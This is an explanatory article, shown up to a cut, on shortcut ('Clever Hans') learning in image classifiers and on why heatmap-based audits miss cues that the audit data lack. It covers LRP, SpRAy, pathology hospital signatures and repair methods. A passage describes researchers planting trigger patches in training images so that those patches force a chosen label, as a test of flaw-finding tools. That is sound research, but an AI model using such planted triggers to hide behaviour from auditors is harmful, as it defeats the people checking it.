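# Hidden shortcuts in deployed classifiers: why explanation methods miss what the test data never show

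## Classifiers, shortcuts and explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "cat" for a photograph, or "arthritis" or "no arthritis" for an X-ray. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. The trained model can give right answers for reasons unrelated to the task, such as detecting a copyright notice instead of recognising an animal. Researchers call this a shortcut, and they use methods that explain a model's decisions partly to find shortcuts before the model is deployed. These methods can miss a shortcut when none of the inputs examined would trigger it.

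*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) illustrates the problem with an animal classifier. A third party trains the model on photographs in which the horse pictures carry a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner, and the model learns to use the tag to identify horses. A buyer receives the trained model without the training data. The buyer's own photographs have no tags, and the model labels them correctly. The buyer also inspects heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that contributed most to a decision, and finds the colour on the animals. So the buyer deploys the model. Some of the new photographs have tags, and the model labels tagged cats as horses.

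The scenario is invented, but the tag has a precedent in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag. The photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the contest's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, one classifier's output changed from car to horse. Unlike the buyer in the invented scenario, they had tagged pictures to examine.

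### What a test set measures

Training data are the labelled examples used to set a model's parameters. Because a model may memorise these examples, developers keep others out of training as test data and measure how often the trained model labels them correctly. This accuracy estimates how well the model will do on new inputs from the same source. A source's distribution is how often each combination of input and label occurs in it. If the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training data, for instance because photographs start to arrive from another website, a distribution shift has occurred and the estimate may no longer hold.

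Developers usually draw the test data at random from the same collection as the training data, so accidental patterns in that collection also appear in the test. For example, rule A might answer "horse" when a picture shows a horse, and rule B when it shows a horse or a copyright tag. The two rules disagree only on tagged pictures of something other than a horse. If tags occur only on horse pictures in the collection, both rules have the same accuracy, however many pictures the test includes. They also agree on every picture the buyer owns, because none of those has a tag.

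Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case in real models when they compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both reached excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC classes such as horse. Heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but mostly the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures left the network's decision virtually unchanged but considerably weakened that of the Fisher vector classifier, a difference the accuracy scores did not show.

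Training can produce Rule B even when Rule A fits the data just as well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons. The training procedure has only inputs and labels, which don't specify how to get from one to the other. A shortcut is often easier to learn than the intended features, and may also be a less noisy predictor. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. Once a model fits most of the examples using the easy feature, its error on them is too small to push the parameters much towards the features that matter, and the model overfits the few examples on which the easy feature does not help. Such a solution often works on data like the training data but can fail under even a minor distribution shift.

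### Clever Hans and the vocabulary of the field

The failure is also named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse with large blinders and reported in *Clever Hans* that 89% of its answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

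The story entered machine learning by more than one route. In research on music recognition, Sturm began using "horse" in 2014 for a system that appears to solve a problem but does not, and used the term again in *The "Horse" Inside* (2016). Goodfellow (2018) retold the story in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, crediting Sturm, and wrote that it inspires many researchers who work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Lapuschkin and colleagues then put "Clever Hans predictors" in the title of their 2019 paper on the tagged horses.

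By then, several terms were in use for the same problem. Steinmann and colleagues list "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder", and observe that researchers often use them informally and that research under each term has developed separately. They propose calling a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. In their scheme, a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, and "Clever Hans behaviour" means the same thing. They would keep "confounder" for its meaning in the study of causes, a common cause that makes two things correlate.

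A *cue* is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. An *invalid strategy* is a model's use of a cue to reach its decision. Cues can come from the way someone collected the data, as with the copyright tag, or from the world itself. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and a model that learns to recognise the water will misjudge a landbird at the shore. *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*, from BIFOLD, the research institute where the pruning work on the horse case originated, gives a similar example in which a model calls a cow on a beach a seal, and the user has no beach photographs that would reveal the error.

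Whether a feature is a cue depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that for classifying habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) likewise hold that deciding ultimately takes domain expertise. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand may predict the patient's age, but a clinician knows that the tag has no bearing on age. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more statistically, as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core features already give, in the training distribution but not in the deployment distribution. This definition does not rely on expert judgement, but applying it requires data from both distributions. The buyer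 of the animal classifier has no access to the training data and, before deployment, no sample of the deployment data.

### Present, encoded, relied on

A classifier does not always use a cue that is present in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested separately whether cues were present in the data and whether text classifiers used them. They worked with MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the odds of the label "contradiction" are almost three times as high when the word "never" occurs (odds ratio 2.86). From patterns of this sort, they selected ten that passed statistical tests. They then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the logical relation the same, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated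 label fell.

The language models BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same collection, but BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern in which "always" or "every" in the first sentence is paired with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was about ten. The counts probably overstate reliance on individual patterns, since a rewrite cannot keep every other property of a sentence fixed and often removed several patterns at once. This problem less easily explains the difference between the models. In a similar result from sound recognition, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) added a background sound to the training recordings of each of five classes and reports evidence that the models learned to use four of them, including wind with birds and laughter with applause. It found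 no such evidence for the fifth, a clock with dogs.

A model may *encode* a cue that is present in the data without using it in its decision. A neural network turns its input into layers of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output, and the cue may be recoverable from these. The standard check is a probe, a small second classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it may be left over from earlier processing and that later computation may never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could predict the count with high accuracy from the activations belonging to the objects, yet replacing those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the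 middle layers, replacing them did flip answers, although probes recovered little of the count there.

Medical models can encode similar amounts of information about a patient's age yet differ widely in how much their performance varies with age. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) compared models whose activations could be used to estimate age about as accurately, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

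A model *relies* on a cue if its predictions change when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. The most direct way to check this is a cue test, which adds the cue to inputs of every class, breaking its link with the label, and measures how the predictions change. Pasting the tag onto the picture of the Ferrari was a cue test on a single image. A cue test is possible only if somebody has thought of the cue.

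Nobody has measured how many classifiers in use rely on cues. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that reliance on spurious features is "quite common" across machine learning benchmarks, but benchmarks are not a sample of deployed systems, and researchers have built some of them to contain cues. The figure of one half comes from Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of both the 2019 paper and the horse scenario. In a joint press release for that paper, TU Berlin's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Müller called it "quite conceivable that as many as half" of AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. The release gives no count or sample to support this conjecture, and Müller himself called for a systematic examination.

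### Explanations and audits

An explanation method is a procedure that reports what a trained model's behaviour depends on, either for a given input or in general. Adebayo and colleagues compare three families of these methods.

*Attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software can draw the scores as a heatmap. Some methods compute the scores by working backwards through the network from the output. The user needs only the model and an input.

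*Concept-based explanation* measures how strongly a model's predictions for a class depend on a concept the user defines, such as stripes or a hospital tag. The result is in human terms and applies to the whole class rather than a single picture. Because the user has to name the concept first, the method will miss a tag that nobody has thought of.

*Ranking of influential training examples* orders the training data by how much each example influenced the model's prediction on one test input. If the model classified a picture of a cat as "horse" and the top of the list consisted of tagged horses, the tag would be an obvious possible cause of the error. The method requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a third-party model, one trained by somebody else, does not have.

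In an *explanation audit*, a person or program inspects explanations and accepts or rejects the model's strategy. The auditor first checks the model's accuracy on the *audit data*, the inputs available for testing and explaining the model before deployment. The auditor then produces explanations for some or all of these inputs and compares them with what is known about the subject. For example, a radiologist would expect a diagnosis of arthritis to depend on the joint and would object to a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag in the margin. If the explanations show that the model uses a cue, the auditor rejects the strategy, and the developers can retrain the model or make it less sensitive to that cue. If the explanations show only relevant features, the auditor accepts the strategy.

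Acceptance is usually treated as a judgement about the whole model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to assess a dog breed classifier. Most saw explanations along with the predictions, while a control group saw only the predictions. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, rather than grading each explanation. The scale ran from "definitely not" to "definitely", which meant that they considered the model reliable. Such a recommendation covers inputs that nobody has seen yet, but it is based on explanations of only the available inputs.

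The buyer of the animal classifier checked it only on *clean inputs*, meaning inputs that do not contain the cue. The heatmaps for these inputs were correct, because a tag that is absent from a picture contributes nothing to the decision on it. The model's use of the tag was a *hidden strategy*, an invalid strategy that the audit data never trigger. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that a model may still have such strategies even if a user accepts its explanations. They expect this to happen in practice when people build on foundation models, which are large multi-purpose models trained by a third party, without full access to the training data.

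## When an invalid strategy survives testing

The buyer of the animal classifier checked its accuracy and heatmaps, but neither check revealed that the model used the tag. One check can catch an invalid strategy that the other misses, depending on whether the audit data contain the cue and, if so, whether the cue occupies a specific part of the input.

| Cue in the audit data | Example | Accuracy | Heatmaps |
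|---|---|---|---|
| Present in one part of the input, always with its usual label | Copyright tag on horse pictures | Stays high | Can highlight the cue |
| Present throughout the input, always with its usual label | Blur or file compression | Stays high | Have no separate region to highlight |
| Absent | Copyright tag, when the buyer's pictures have none | Stays high | Highlight only what the model uses on clean inputs |

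Heatmaps could expose the tag in PASCAL VOC because the test pictures included tagged horses. A few tagged pictures of other classes would have lowered accuracy only slightly. If 1% of cat pictures have a tag and the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy on cats drops by one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. Their real photographs were WebP files and their generated ones were JPEGs, and the two formats leave different compression traces across the whole frame. On test pictures of products it had never seen, the detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. When they converted the generated test pictures to WebP as well, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly been recognising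 the file format.

Their first repair shows how easily such a strategy can survive a second test. They converted the generated training pictures to WebP and retrained the model, which scored 0.9976 on test pictures prepared in the same way. But when given generated pictures in their original format, it caught only 24.7% of them and assigned them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. Only the generated pictures had gone through the new conversion, and the model had learned to recognise its traces. Heatmaps are poorly suited to finding this kind of cue. A heatmap might colour the product in the photograph, but the reader could not tell whether the model was responding to the product or to the compression of those pixels.

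*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes another kind of cue that people cannot see as a distinct mark. The cue is a photograph's frequency content, which is roughly how finely brightness and colour vary across it. The paper also points out that benchmarks of unfamiliar kinds of pictures do not account for shortcuts present in those pictures. A model may therefore pass a test on data from a new source by using the same cue as before.

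When the audit data lack the cue, better heatmaps of the same inputs cannot reveal it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that all explanation tools that rely on a dataset can characterise only the behaviour that features in the available data bring about. Linhardt and colleagues measured how much such an audit can miss. They trained a network on handwritten digits after adding a three-pixel mark to the corner of 70% of the 8s. When they put the mark on every test digit, the network's accuracy was about 30% lower than on clean digits. A user with only clean digits could not have detected that loss.

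### A toy network

A network with two units is enough to show why explanations of clean inputs can look correct. Linhardt and colleagues sketch the horse classifier with one unit, a₂, that detects horses and another, a₃, that responds to copyright tags. Suppose that a₂ is 2 when the picture shows a horse and 0 otherwise, and that a₃ is 1 when there is a tag and 0 otherwise. The network computes

horse score = 1·a₂ + 3·a₃

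and answers "horse" when the score is above 1.5. A unit's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation, so the two contributions add up to the score.

| Picture | Contribution of a₂ | Contribution of a₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean horse | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 | Horse |
| Clean cat | 1 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 | Not a horse |
| Tagged horse | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 | Horse |
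| Tagged cat | 1 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 | Horse |

If only horses have tags in the training data, the network classifies every training picture and every clean picture correctly. For a clean horse, the explanation correctly attributes the whole score to the horse detector. The network misclassifies only the tagged cat.

The simplest form of pruning would change the weight of a₃ from 3 to 0. The new network ignores tags and labels the tagged cat correctly. On a clean picture, a₃ is 0, so its contribution is 0 with either weight. The two networks therefore give the same score and the same contributions on every clean picture, and an auditor with a million clean pictures could not use these numbers to tell them apart. More elaborate attribution methods have the same problem. Linhardt and colleagues show that in several common ones, including layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients,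 the unit's activation is a factor in its score, so a unit with zero activation gets a score of zero, however large its weight.

The auditor could ask instead how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The input gradient answers this question for every pixel at once. For a pixel x, the chain rule gives

∂score/∂x = 1·∂a₂/∂x + 3·∂a₃/∂x

Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a₃ = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the pixels that equals 1 when a tag is present and −1 on a given clean picture. A slight change to one pixel might move z to −0.99, but a₃ stays at 0. Its gradient is therefore zero, and multiplying it by the weight of 3 still gives zero. The score responds only to a change large enough to push z above zero, which in practice means drawing a good part of a tag.

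The networks do differ in their weights, and an auditor who inspected this one's weights could find the 3. In a network with millions of weights, the auditor would also have to discover what the unit detects. The example also assumes that the tag detector outputs exactly zero on clean pictures. If a real detector responded weakly to other lettering, for example, it would activate slightly on some clean pictures.

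Heavy reliance on a cue can cause noticeable errors even on clean inputs. If training had left a₂ with a weight of only 0.5, a clean horse would score 1, below the threshold, and the buyer would notice that the model missed horses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment on small photographs of animals and vehicles. As the share of dog pictures with an added patch rose in the training data, the model made more errors both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. An audit with clean inputs may therefore catch a cue that was present in most of its class. A rarer cue is harder to catch this way, because the model has enough ordinary examples to learn the valid features as well.

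### How many inputs are enough

Suppose that a cue occurs in a fraction p of the pictures from some source, and that an auditor draws n of them at random. Each picture lacks the cue with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them do is

P(no cue in n pictures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

ISIC 2019 is a public collection of skin lesion photographs. Linhardt and colleagues report that 1.5% of its training images of melanocytic nevus, the common mole, contain a coloured patch. An auditor who draws 50 of these images at random has a 47% chance of seeing no patch. With 200 images, the chance is 5%.

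If a cue appears in a small fraction p of pictures, a tester needs about 3/p pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, 43.8% of the training pictures of cartons contain a watermark or web address, so six pictures would be enough. For mountain bikes, 2.8% of the pictures have a grey frame around the image, so a tester would need 106.

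Networks can learn much rarer cues than these. Casper and colleagues planted flaws in an image classifier to test tools for finding them. For some of these flaws, they pasted a small image, such as a smiley face, into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. Adding the same image to new pictures then produced the planted label in 92% to 98% of cases. At that rate of one in 3,000, an auditor would need to look at about 9,000 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. However, the changed labels made these cues easier to learn than accidental ones. In a picture of a wallet labelled "bullfrog", only the smiley face predicts the label, whereas in a tagged horse picture the horse predicts it too.

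In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few correctly labelled training images of one class in each of three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image clearly raised the predicted probability of that class. With a pattern of strong random noise, three training examples were enough to increase this rate significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class tested. Noise spread over the whole image, the kind of cue for which heatmaps are least useful, generally had a stronger effect than small, compact patterns.

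They also tested natural cues by removing one setting, such as autumn, from a collection of photographs of objects, then putting back ten pictures that showed a single kind of object in that setting. Those ten made up less than 0.02% of the training data. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to label other objects in that setting as that kind of object. The other four trials showed no such effect, so a network may or may not learn a rare natural cue.

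Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in the experiments with added patterns. In CIFAR-10, one of the three collections, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% whether the training data contained no examples of the pattern or a thousand. If a cue appears in three of the 50,000 training pictures, an auditor would have to draw about 50,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A cue this rare will cause few errors unless it becomes more common in use, and Yang and colleagues consider that kind of distribution shift the main danger.

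These numbers hold only if the audit data come from a source in which the cue occurs. If p = 0 in that source, the probability of seeing no cue is 1 for every n. The buyer of the animal classifier could take another 100,000 photographs with the same camera and learn nothing about tags. An auditor can also accidentally reduce p to zero, for instance by discarding pictures with watermarks because they look untidy.

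In an explanation audit, n is the number of explanations someone inspects. A clinic might have 5,000 pictures of moles, about 75 of them with a coloured patch. If a dermatologist inspects 50 heatmaps chosen at random, there is about a 47% chance that none of them includes a patch. Choosing only pictures the model got wrong would make finding a patch even less likely, because the patch leads to right answers as long as it occurs only on moles.

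### The conditions for survival

An invalid strategy can pass both checks and go on to cause harm when five conditions hold together:

1. The cue predicts the label in the training data, so the model can learn to use it.
2. The audit data lack the cue, or contain it only with its usual label and in a form that the explanations do not make visible.
3. Nobody suspects the cue, so nobody runs a cue test for it.
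4. The auditor cannot examine the training data.
5. The cue and the label come apart only after deployment.

If the cue and the label always occurred together, the model would keep giving right answers for the wrong reason. Accuracy would have fallen if the audit data had included enough cases where they didn't. An auditor who suspected copyright tags could run a cue test on a few cat images and find out within minutes whether the model relied on them. Access to the training data is a weaker safeguard because somebody still has to notice the cue, and the tags in PASCAL VOC were overlooked for a long time.

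Anyone who uses a third-party model without its training data meets the fourth condition from the start. That makes the third more likely, because people often get the idea for a cue test by looking through the data. The fifth depends on where the audit data come from. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. They could confirm a test on independent external data in only 173 (24.5%). They add that even data from another place or period may share scanners, preprocessing or institutional habits with the development data, so the cue and the label may still occur together.

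A flaw in a foundation model can also spread to the classifiers built on it. Many foundation models learn from unlabelled data, and developers then train small classifiers for particular tasks on the numerical representation the model produces for each input. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports invalid strategies in many models trained without labels and warns that a single flaw can carry over to many later tasks. Each developer may see only the data for one task. Phuntsho and colleagues describe the training collections of foundation models as broad and incompletely documented, which makes it hard to reconstruct what went into them.

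### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The best-measured example comes from pathology, where hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. These differences leave a signature on the digital slide that has no medical meaning. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain how a classifier can come to rely on this signature. Training on unlabelled slides rewards a model for capturing whatever structure recurs in them, including the signature. If a developer then trains a cancer classifier on mostly malignant slides from one hospital and mostly benign slides from another, the classifier can get many answers right by recognising the hospital.

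PathoROB is a public benchmark that measures how strongly pathology foundation models encode the hospital signature. It contains 99,392 small image patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. Researchers at BIFOLD and several partner institutions applied it to 20 models. Probes could identify the hospital from a model's representation of a patch with 88% to 98% accuracy.

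The benchmark's main score, the robustness index, asks which patches a model represents as similar. For each patch, it looks at the nearest neighbours in the representation and counts two kinds. Matches show the same biological class but come from another hospital, while distractors show a different class but come from the same hospital. Summed over all patches,

robustness index = matches / (matches + distractors)

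The index runs from 0, where these patches lie close together only because they come from the same hospital, to 1, where they do so only because they share the same biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. In BIFOLD's illustration of this range, Phikon-v2 separates patches first by hospital, whereas Virchow2 separates them first into normal tissue and tumour and only then by hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), an earlier study of fewer models, also found that biology dominated in only one of them, Virchow2.

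Grisi and colleagues later found that a single index can hide weak spots. It leaves out every patch that has neither a match nor a distractor among its nearest neighbours, and in one collection of slides for tumour detection, Camelyon, this excluded more than half the patches for every model. Their own measure searches further out until it has found five of each kind, and gives every patch a margin:

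margin = (d_D − d_M) / (d_D + d_M)

d_M is the average distance to the five nearest matches and d_D is the average distance to the five nearest distractors, so a negative margin means that the hospital has more influence than the biology. On Camelyon, the typical patch had a negative margin in seven of 20 pathology models. The share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. The models did better on two other collections, where the typical patch had a negative margin in one model on the first and in none on the second. On both collections, every model still had some patches for which the hospital had more influence.

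A classifier may not rely on a signature that the representation encodes, so Grisi and colleagues tested for reliance separately. They trained small cancer classifiers on data in which they gradually tied the diagnosis more closely to the hospital. Classifiers lost more performance when the underlying model had low margins. On hospitals included in the training data, ranking the models by margin closely matched ranking them by performance loss (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93). The match was weaker on new hospitals (0.64 to 0.85), where classifiers also have to handle unfamiliar slides. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

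Developers can weaken the signature once they know about it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Phuntsho and colleagues report that further training ten models for this purpose raised their average robustness index from about 0.72 to 0.87. But everyone who measured the signature knew in advance which cue to look for and had slides labeled by hospital. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot identify a cue that nobody has specified. Both measures also need slides from at least two hospitals, because otherwise a patch cannot have any matches. A hospital that buys a pathology model and tests it only on its own slides therefore cannot compute either measure.

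## The case that explanations expose invalid strategies

The researchers who measured hospital signatures knew which cue they were looking for. Several groups in Berlin, around Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, argue that explanations can also reveal cues that nobody suspects. They have used explanations to find flaws in several models with good test scores. They think an auditor who misses a flaw may have looked at too few explanations or at the wrong kind, and that better methods can correct both mistakes. They do not hold that explanations find every flaw, since Müller and Montavon also co-wrote the scenario with the animal classifier.

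Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that accuracy is an inefficient way to learn how a model works. An auditor who relied on outputs alone, they point out, would have to test the model on every possible variation of the input, and real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. An auditor can learn more from each picture with an explanation, since a heatmap can reveal a cue the model used even when its answer is right.

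### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of these findings come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the model's output score for a class and divides that score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each unit contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The rule for each step is

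R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, its share of the output score. z_ij is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, usually unit i's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The fraction is unit i's share of the input to unit j. These shares add up to 1 for each unit j, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output score.

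In the toy network described earlier, a tagged horse scores 5. The first step gives 2 to the horse detector and 3 to the tag detector. Suppose that the horse detector receives half its input from the head and half from the legs, and that the tag detector receives three quarters from the lettering and one quarter from the frame around it. The second step then gives:

| Part of the picture | Calculation | Relevance |
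|---|---|---|
| Head | 1/2 × 2 | 1 |
| Legs | 1/2 × 2 | 1 |
| Lettering on the tag | 3/4 × 3 | 2.25 |
| Frame of the tag | 1/4 × 3 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 5 |

In real networks some contributions are negative, so the sum in the denominator can come close to zero and make the shares enormous. Some versions of the rule add a small constant to the denominator, so the pixel scores add up only approximately. Others treat positive and negative contributions separately.

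Unlike the input gradient, LRP divides up the score that the model gave. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a neural network that had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP gave high relevance to the ball itself, while the gradient was highest around it, where a change in the ball's position would have affected the output most. As training went on, LRP also gave more relevance to the tunnels at the edges of the wall, through which the network had learned to send the ball. The gradient maps did not highlight the tunnels, so an auditor who used only gradients would have missed this strategy.

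### The horse photographs

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) first discovered the tag on the horse photographs when they adapted LRP to Fisher vector classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*. These classifiers summarise a picture using statistics of many small, overlapping areas. The last step of LRP therefore spreads each area's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser. To check that the heatmaps were meaningful, the researchers replaced parts of the pictures with random noise. The classifier's score fell faster when they started with the most relevant parts than when they chose parts at random.

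They then compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of an object above all other pictures.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

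The Fisher vector classifier used invalid strategies in classes where it did well. For boats, it relied mainly on the water below them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the picture as "aeroplane". For horses, it relied on the tag, which was present in both the training and the test data. Someone who saw only the numbers would have worried about sheep instead, but the heatmaps for sheep highlighted mostly wool, which is at least part of the animal.

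Bach and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. PASCAL VOC supplies a box around each object, so they could divide the average relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings. In the 2019 study, this ratio was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher vector classifier in most classes, but the network had a flaw of its own.

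### Clustering the heatmaps of a whole class

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that flaw with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method for examining more heatmaps than a person could look through. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every available picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting graph into clusters.
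4. Pick out the classes with clearly separate clusters, and inspect some pictures from each cluster.

The word "spectral" refers to the third step, in which the software calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix L = D − W. Here W records which heatmaps are linked, and D records how many links each one has. The eigenvalues are numbers that reflect the structure of the graph. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the auditor looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

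The method found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on horse pictures. In one cluster, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another it relied on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The other two clusters contained pictures with a tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one connected group, because the tag covers very few pixels.

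The neural network had learned to treat strips of plain blue at the top and bottom of a picture as evidence of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge, which added such strips to photographs of aeroplanes in flight. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. To confirm the finding, they changed the padding. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, and sky-blue strips raised it for pictures of other things. This flaw was milder than the Fisher vector classifier's use of the tag, because the network did not depend mainly on the strips.

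The aeroplane case supports the argument that auditors miss flaws because they look at too few explanations. The dermatologist in the earlier example, who inspected only 50 heatmaps, could easily have seen no coloured patch. SpRAy would process the heatmaps of all the clinic's pictures and leave the dermatologist a few clusters to inspect, but it would expose the patches only if they formed a cluster of their own. The tags formed two clusters, presumably because they end up in different places when upright and wide photographs are made the same size. A patch that can appear anywhere may not form a clear cluster.

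Comparing eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but not for the thousand in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) automated the comparison in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Their method measures how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters, averages the result over several ways of clustering them, and ranks the classes by this average so that an auditor can start at the top. A high-ranking class is only a candidate for a hidden shortcut, because a cluster may also reflect a legitimate variety of the object. Anders and colleagues note that telling the two apart often takes knowledge of the subject.

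### From detection to repair

Anders and colleagues also developed Class Artifact Compensation, a set of methods for repairing a model once an auditor has identified a cue. The obvious repair, deleting the affected pictures and retraining the model, also discards any useful features those pictures contain, and training a large model twice can be expensive.

Their first method, augmentative compensation, adds the cue to training pictures of other classes and continues training the model. For the animal classifier, this would mean pasting tags onto pictures of cats. The tag would then no longer predict the label, so the model would have to rely on other features.

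Projective compensation changes the model with little or no further training. It collects the activations in one layer for pictures with and without the cue, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. This yields a direction v, a vector of length 1 along which the activations shift when the cue is present. A new step in the network then replaces each activation vector x with

h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

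where z is the average activation vector of the clean pictures. The product vᵀx measures how far x extends in the direction of the cue. The formula removes that amount and puts in the amount typical of a clean picture.

In the toy network, the activation vector consists of a₂ and a₃, and the cue direction is v = (0, 1). Clean pictures have a₃ = 0, so the new step sets a₃ to 0 for every picture. The score of the tagged cat falls from 3 to 0, and the clean horse keeps its score of 2. The method assumes that nothing else the model needs lies in the direction v, which may not be true in real layers. If the same direction also helped the model to recognise road signs, for example, the repair would damage that ability.

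The published version, *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (2022), reports that these methods significantly reduced models' use of cues. It applies them to ImageNet, the skin lesion photographs of ISIC 2019, and Adience, a collection of face photographs. Both repairs require an auditor to find the tag first, because the auditor must either paste it onto images of cats or calculate its direction.

### Separating the reasons within a heatmap

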